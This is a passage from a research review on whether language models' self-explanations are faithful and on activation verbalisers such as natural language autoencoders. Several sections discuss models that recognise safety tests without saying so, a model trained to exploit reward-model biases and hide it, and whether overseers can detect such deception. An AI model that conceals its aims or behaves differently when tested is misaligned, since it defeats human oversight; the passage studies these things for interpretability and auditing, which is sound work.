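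The choice of test cases determines whether such an error is detected. An image with a shadow and no scanner mark would expose this one. Mayne and colleagues draw their cases from real data to keep them realistic, since artificial changes can produce patients who make no medical sense. But real data preserve the correlations that let a wrong explanation succeed. If two features almost always change together, the test will rarely include a case that separates them.

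An explanation can also help a predictor for reasons that have little to do with its content. If a model writes that a decision was "a close call", the predictor learns that a small change may reverse it. That information is true and useful, but it doesn't show what the decision depended on.

The principle itself has exceptions too. A predictor who knows that Haiku adds small numbers correctly can already predict its answer to 37 + 59, so neither the story about carrying nor the account of the two paths would improve the prediction. Both imply the same answers, so the test gives no way to distinguish them. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, simulatability bears on behavioural faithfulness, and a claim about internal steps needs evidence from inside the model.

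For many purposes, a model's behaviour matters most. A model's explanations can help a hospital predict which patients the model will treat differently, and Mayne and colleagues have shown this more directly than ratings of plausibility could. The hospital would still have to allow for misleading explanations, which look no different from the others.

### Training models to disclose influences

If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-explanation, rewarding it directly might make models' explanations more accurate. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* with two models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

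One training method inserts a word or phrase into a question. For example, a question states that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and asks whether the reason was to be helpful or to take credit. The altered version states that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. The model answers both versions and explains its answer to the altered one. It earns a reward for mentioning "secretly" in that explanation if the word changed its answer, and for leaving the word out if it didn't.

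The tests by Chen and Young counted only cases in which the insertion changed the answer (I = 1), so a model that mentioned every hint would have scored 100%. Cheah and colleagues' measure is the correlation, over the whole dataset, between I and whether the model mentions the insertion (M), so a model gets no credit for mentioning everything or nothing. If 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the model mentions 40 of those and 10 of the rest, the correlation is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / 50², or 0.60.

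Before training, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation was close to zero. The researchers first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose to more than 0.66, but the models still did not mention the influential insertions when they explained their answers. Directly rewarding disclosure raised the correlation between influence and mention to as much as 0.664. It reached 0.691 on a kind of question absent from the training data. The researchers checked for shortcuts, such as copying large parts of the question into the explanation, and found no sign that these accounted for the improvement.

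Self-explanations therefore need not hide what influenced an answer. But the reward concerns only a single inserted phrase, so an explanation can earn it while misdescribing everything else that affected the answer. The models may also have learned which kinds of phrase tend to change answers. Someone who knew nothing about the model's computation could still guess that "secretly" makes a generous motive less likely.

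Results on a second kind of insertion, a user's opinion about the answer, leave this possibility open. Some of Llama3.1-8B's skill transferred from inserted words to opinions, but none transferred from opinions to inserted words. Qwen3-8B's skill did not transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues say they cannot yet explain the difference. A general ability to detect influences on an answer should transfer more reliably than this.

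### Actionability

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that existing tests can determine whether self-explanations are faithful. Most of the tests change the input and compare outputs, so they depend on the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020. All of these assumptions are harder to defend for language models. A model can change its answer because of a missing comma, which makes it hard to say when two inputs are similar. It may also predict the sentiment of a review that no longer contains any words that express sentiment, because it relies on what it learned in training.

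Their position paper therefore proposes a third criterion besides plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is *actionable* if it helps people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a similar criterion, utility, which researchers can measure directly by testing whether an explanation helps users achieve their goal. A faithful explanation may not be actionable. For example, a circuit diagram of a medical model would not help most patients make decisions about their care.

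Herrewijnen and colleagues insist that actionability complements faithfulness but does not replace it, because people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, rather than as accounts of how a model reached its conclusion. The two recommendations are sometimes hard to reconcile. If a model lists the clinical evidence for and against a diagnosis, a doctor can check each item against the patient's records, and the list may improve the decision even if the model based its answer on something else. But if an applicant asks why a bank's model refused a loan, and the model gives low income as the reason when it relied on the applicant's address, a higher income may change nothing.

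Herrewijnen and colleagues also propose using a language model only to word the explanation. A method that examines the model being explained supplies the evidence, and the language model puts it into terms that a patient or a loan applicant can follow. Because the language model may omit, exaggerate or invent causal claims, they recommend a fixed format for its output and a check of the text against the original evidence.

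## Text decoded from activations, 2024 to 2026

An *activation verbaliser* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Its output is as easy to read as a model's explanation of itself, but it is produced from the model's activations, not by asking the model about its answer. The first verbalisers answered questions about an activation. Since May 2026, there have also been verbalisers that describe an activation without being asked a question.

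### Asking questions about an activation

Researchers take an activation from the *target* model, insert it into the verbaliser in place of a token's representation, and add a question about it in English. Some methods, such as Patchscopes, use an ordinary language model as the verbaliser without further training. Others train the verbaliser to answer such questions, and Karvonen and colleagues call these trained verbalisers *activation oracles*.

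Training an oracle requires activations whose content the researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an assistant to include a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and is asked how the assistant engages the user. The researchers know from the user's instruction that the right answer mentions paradoxes.

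The wording of a question can also lead an oracle toward an answer. Fraser-Taliente's group trained its own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed their scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The group thinks its minimal training, on a single narrow set of questions, probably made both problems worse.

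### The verbaliser's own knowledge

A verbaliser is a language model, so it may know the answer to a question without reading it from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared Patchscopes and a trained verbaliser with the same language model given only the input text and the question. For Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), the baseline with only the text and question averaged 0.64, the same as the trained verbaliser, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. Tests of this kind therefore can't show that a verbaliser has found anything beyond the input.

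In a harder test, Li and colleagues taught a target model facts about imaginary people. When the facts matched what the people's names suggested, the trained verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts so that a name no longer indicated the person's country, it was right 3% of the time. With invented names and invented attributes, it got nothing right. They then taught the invented facts to the verbaliser instead, and gave it activations from a target that had never seen them. The verbaliser still produced the "right" answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but even a guess had to use answers that only the verbaliser had learned.

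The scores near zero are less conclusive because, although the target model had learned the facts, they may not have been in the activations that the verbaliser received. In a later version of the experiment, a linear probe on the target's activations was right only about 25% of the time, about as often as a trained verbaliser.

There is also evidence that verbalisers can express information that the input does not contain. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reports that Karvonen and colleagues' oracles recovered secrets that had been fine-tuned into a target model and never appeared in its conversations.

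### How a natural language autoencoder works

Oracles can learn only from activations with known content. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoder* removes this restriction by turning an activation into text and then turning the text back into an activation. Training favors text that lets the second step recover the original activation. Sparse autoencoders also learn by rebuilding activations, but they use a list of features instead of English.

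The method needs two models, which both start as copies of the target. The *verbaliser* reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation h in place of one token's embedding, and writes four or five short passages, z. The *reconstructor* is a copy of the target that stops at the layer h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear adjustment turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h, written AR(z). Training reduces the average squared error,

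L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

with every activation scaled to length 1. To report the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained, the score that Korznikov and colleagues used for sparse autoencoders,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

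A copy of the target model initially writes nonsense when one of its own later activations replaces a word's embedding, because it has not been trained on such input. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. The researchers cut passages of text off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each passage up to the cut. They asked Claude which features a language model would use to predict the next word, and what it must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser learned to write the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The verbaliser thus learned to describe a model's thinking from Claude's guesses about it. This stage alone reaches a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

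In the main stage there are no summaries to copy. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the verbaliser's text as input and the original activation as the target. The verbaliser can't learn this way, since it picks its words by sampling and the error can't be traced back through those choices. It learns by reinforcement, with the reward

r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

In the versions for openly available models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that score better than the others. If three descriptions lead to reconstruction errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the first becomes more likely and the third less likely. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from how it wrote after the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction score kept rising.

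The finished autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explain between 60% and 80% of the variance. Training and using them takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each description takes about 500 tokens to write.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The score measures how much of the activation can be recovered from the text, so believing the descriptions requires other evidence.

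### Editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line ending in "grab it" that had activated "rabbit" features in the earlier study of Haiku, and the verbaliser's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit again and again. They edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "carrots" became "cheese" and "habit" became "house". The reconstructor turned the original z and the edited version z′ into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break:

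Δ = AR(z′) − AR(z)

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. When α was at least 0.5, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at roughly half, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". They also tried replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan.

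The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change may simply have pushed the model towards saying it. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of one token in the formula and added the resulting difference at that token. This made odd answers more common, and adding a random vector had less effect. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

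### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the only obvious cue in the prompt was the word "vodka". The descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In the five such conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to the language of the reply long before the reply began and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

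The descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They confirmed this by finding examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

The researchers think the activations represented a strong, persistent assumption that the user's first language was Russian. But the activations might instead have represented preparation to write in Russian, and nothing about the user. The faulty training data would explain both equally well, so they can't be used to determine which interpretation is correct.

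### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, and may not say that it has recognised the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unspoken recognition in Opus 4.6 by describing the activations at 50 random tokens of each response. A language model then checked each description for signs that Opus thought it was in a test, and one was enough to flag the conversation. Nobody can observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed three things that ought to affect that belief.

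The method flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never mentioned a test. The researchers then steered the model with a direction taken from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that did not. In all six evaluations tested, steering towards the announcement raised the share of flagged conversations and steering away lowered it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The share of flagged conversations fell or stayed the same in every case, though several differences were within the noise.

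Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but not that this state is a belief. They argue that a state that responded to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. Formatting doesn't explain the steering result well, since the steering direction came from a statement about testing. But a state that represents the topic of testing would fit all three results. Both of the flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, as one would expect if the method sometimes detects the topic instead of a belief.

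The percentages are useful only for comparisons. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, checking 50 of them would falsely flag about 5% of conversations. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the model stated its awareness in more conversations than the method flagged. The 50 tokens usually fell outside those statements, but even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no awareness.

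### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

The auditing task used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden aim. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score replies during training. One bias favored recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that Haiku knew it was exploiting documented biases.

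Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any of the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent obtained a recipe containing chocolate and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The natural language autoencoder did not help agents find significantly more individual biases. It also did not help when the agent could search the documents used in the first stage of training, because a search for "reward model" found the fictional study almost at once.

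The concern that Li and colleagues raised applies here too. The verbaliser's later training data did not mention the fictional study, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. It could have described the study without using the activation. An auditor may not mind, because the copy's knowledge is also evidence of what the audited model had learned, but it is weaker evidence that the activation held this knowledge when the audited model wrote the recipe. The activation did make some difference, since verbalisers trained on a later layer named specific biases but did not mention reward models.

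### False claims about the input

One description of the couplet quoted a line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 pick out the descriptions' claims about the input and check them against the text. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat while training improved the reconstruction. General claims about the theme were right more often than names and quotations. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable, so the researchers advise looking for repeated themes and distrusting single details.

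They also tested whether the reconstructor uses false claims, by deleting claims one at a time and measuring how much the error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on a single claim. The test also covers only claims that can be checked against the text, which excludes claims that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects it is being tested.

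An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï describes, suggests that good reconstruction hardly depends on plausible claims. They trained one autoencoder from a warm start of implausible descriptions and another from the usual kind. The two reached similar reconstruction scores, 0.68 and 0.70. A language model judged 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible and 7.6% of the second's. The second's share had been 21% before reinforcement learning. The rate of false claims in the Claude autoencoders stayed flat, but the two studies used different models and measures.

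### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this weakness follows from the objective. For an activation to be rebuilt from a description, the description has to identify the activation but doesn't have to explain what it does. They imagine a description with two parts. The first links a state to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second interprets the state as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to locate the state. If so, the reconstruction would be equally good whether the second part was true, false or missing.

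The reward depends on the text only through AR(z), so if AR(z₁) = AR(z₂), the two descriptions get the same reward, regardless of their content. Suppose a description of unit h1 in the X-ray network reads, "On when there is a shadow on the lung, and decides the diagnosis." A reconstructor can set h1 exactly from the first half. The second half is false, but including it does not lower the reward.

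Over many examples, the reconstructor might learn that any phrase the verbaliser uses consistently goes with a certain kind of state. "Softening bad news" could then help reconstruction, but so could "estimating the reader's social class" if the verbaliser always wrote that for the same states. The penalty on drifting makes such a change less likely, but it ties the verbaliser to the wording of the warm start, which reflects Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

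The steering results are a harder challenge for Šekrst and Geld, because editing what a description said about rewards changed the model's behavior. They agree that such words can change the reconstruction. They reply that "penalty" picks out a different region of activation space from "reward", and that the score measures whether the reconstruction reaches the right region. The researchers learned whether the state in that region plays the role the word suggests by steering Opus 4.6 and looking at its answers.

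The steering results still count in favour of the descriptions, even though that answer is right about the training objective. Swapping "reward" for "penalty" changed the answers in the predicted direction, which a purely identifying description would give no reason to expect.

However, these results are weaker than those of the swap from Texas to California. Šekrst and Geld note that the state might be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give certain answers, and that all three could respond in the same way. Pushing the activation towards "even numbers are penalised" might also make the model avoid even numbers whether or not the original description of the activation was right. Comparison with a random vector doesn't rule this out. Making the same change at other tokens, as in the earlier study of the couplet, would be a better control.

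Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods, as they did in their case studies. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works for ordinary behaviour but not for hidden aims or strategic deception, because researchers have nothing to check the hypothesis against in a production model. They propose that reports separate claims that identify a state from claims about its role, and mark the second kind as untested until an intervention supports them. The same editing procedure could test these claims. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that claim. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare the result with what the claim implies.

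They also want to treat the rate of false claims about the input as a lower bound on the rate of false claims about the model's workings. This is a sensible warning, but it doesn't establish a bound, because claims about the model's workings could be wrong less often. They might be mostly vague, for example, and vague claims about the input were more accurate than specific ones.

### Descriptions with one false claim

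Denamganaï tested a related distinction. The verbaliser is not trained to rule out false descriptions, so he expected its text to identify an activation without helping readers tell a true description of it from a similar false one. The work is a draft and covers only one released autoencoder, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

He used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human overseer. It turns a candidate description c into an activation, and the candidate's score is the cosine of the angle between that and the real activation h:

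score(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

The first test compared the description of each of 40 activations with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The correct description scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

The second test pitted the right description against copies in which another language model had changed one claim, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Over 35 conversations, the standard error was 6.7 percentage points and the 95% interval was 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is not clearly above chance.

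This may be because a light rewording increases the reconstruction error far more than a false claim does. The reconstruction is already about 22 degrees from the true activation. A single false claim increased this angle by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

A private code between the verbaliser and the reconstructor could also produce poor results, because the reconstructor might decode another model's edits incorrectly. Denamganaï found little sign of such a code. When an outside model reworded a description, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% as far as it did when a description from another conversation was substituted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the Claude autoencoders, whose scores fell only slightly when the descriptions were paraphrased or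 translated into French.

The figure may be low partly because Denamganaï treats the verbaliser's own description as true, although verbalisers make many false claims about the input. When the original claim was false, the edit replaced it with another false claim, so neither option was true. If this happened in half of the comparisons and the original won half of those, it would have won about 70% of the rest, which is still weak but better than 60.2%.

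He also regards the reconstructor as an upper limit on what a human overseer could learn from the text, since it was trained with the verbaliser and has access to the real activation. His own results give some reason to doubt this, because the reconstructor's output contains information that comparing angles doesn't capture. A small probe trained on that output distinguished original descriptions from reworded ones with a score of 0.903, while comparing angles scored 0.533. He has not yet tested whether such a probe would also detect false claims.

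### Three kinds of truth

Anyone who has the conversation could check whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright. Denamganaï therefore separates three kinds of truth that a description could contain. The first concerns the input and can be checked against the conversation. The second covers whatever the hidden state itself determines. The third concerns the whole process that produced the state, including what the model plans or intends.

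For an X-ray with both a shadow and a scanner mark, "The image has a scanner mark" is true of the input, "Unit h2 is on" is true of the hidden state, and "The output copies h2" is true of the process. The activation is (1, 1), and it would be the same in a network whose output copied h1. Someone who knew the exact activation but nothing else about the network could not tell which unit determined the output.

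Denamganaï says that an activation settles a claim only if the claim is true of every run that would produce the same activation. Some truths about the process meet this condition, and an overseer most needs the ones that the conversation leaves open. His experiment tests only claims about the input. He argues that these are easier to decode than plans and intentions, so failure on them gives no reason to expect success on the harder claims. But it doesn't prove that decoding would fail on those too, since an activation might represent an intention more distinctly than a detail of the prompt.

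To test such claims, researchers would need to know the model's internal state in advance. Denamganaï suggests creating that state, for example by steering the model while leaving the conversation unchanged. Two runs would then have the same text but different internal states, so a verbaliser that could tell them apart must be using information from the activation.

### Reducing invented details

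*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method intended to reduce false claims by separating reading an activation from answering questions about it. The method first turns the activation back into an approximation of the input text, without access to any question. A separate language model then answers questions from that text alone, so a researcher can inspect the text to see where an answer came from.

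Training begins with copying the input text. The method then generates eight versions for each activation and learns to prefer the better ones. The reward depends on whether the text supports an answer to a question about the general meaning, whether it supports an answer to a question about a detail, and how well its names and numbers match those in the input. With a small model reading activations from Llama 3.1, this second stage raised the average score on the questions from 0.389 to 0.624. The best competing method scored 0.492.

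Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, which were unlike its training data. They compared it with an activation oracle and two other verbalisers trained on questions.

| | Competing methods | New method, copying only | New method, after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 0.01–0.09 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Invented name | 0.87–0.99 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
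| Correct sex | 0.99–1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Age within two years | 0.32–0.39 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Key medical finding | 0.01–0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The new method invents far fewer names, mostly because it seldom gives one. Out of 100 patients, it would name about three correctly and ten wrongly. Omitting a name is better than inventing one, but the method still rarely reads the name from the activation. The improvement came before preference training, which slightly increased the number of invented names. Preference training also made the answers about patients' sex no better than those of a model with no information about the patient; both scored 0.70.

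Zhao and colleagues did not include a natural language autoencoder in the comparison, so the results don't show whether their method invents less than Anthropic's. Their training also has a different goal. A perfect score would mean recovering the input text, which an auditor usually has already. In the X-ray case, the method could correctly report both the shadow and the scanner mark without indicating which one determined the output.
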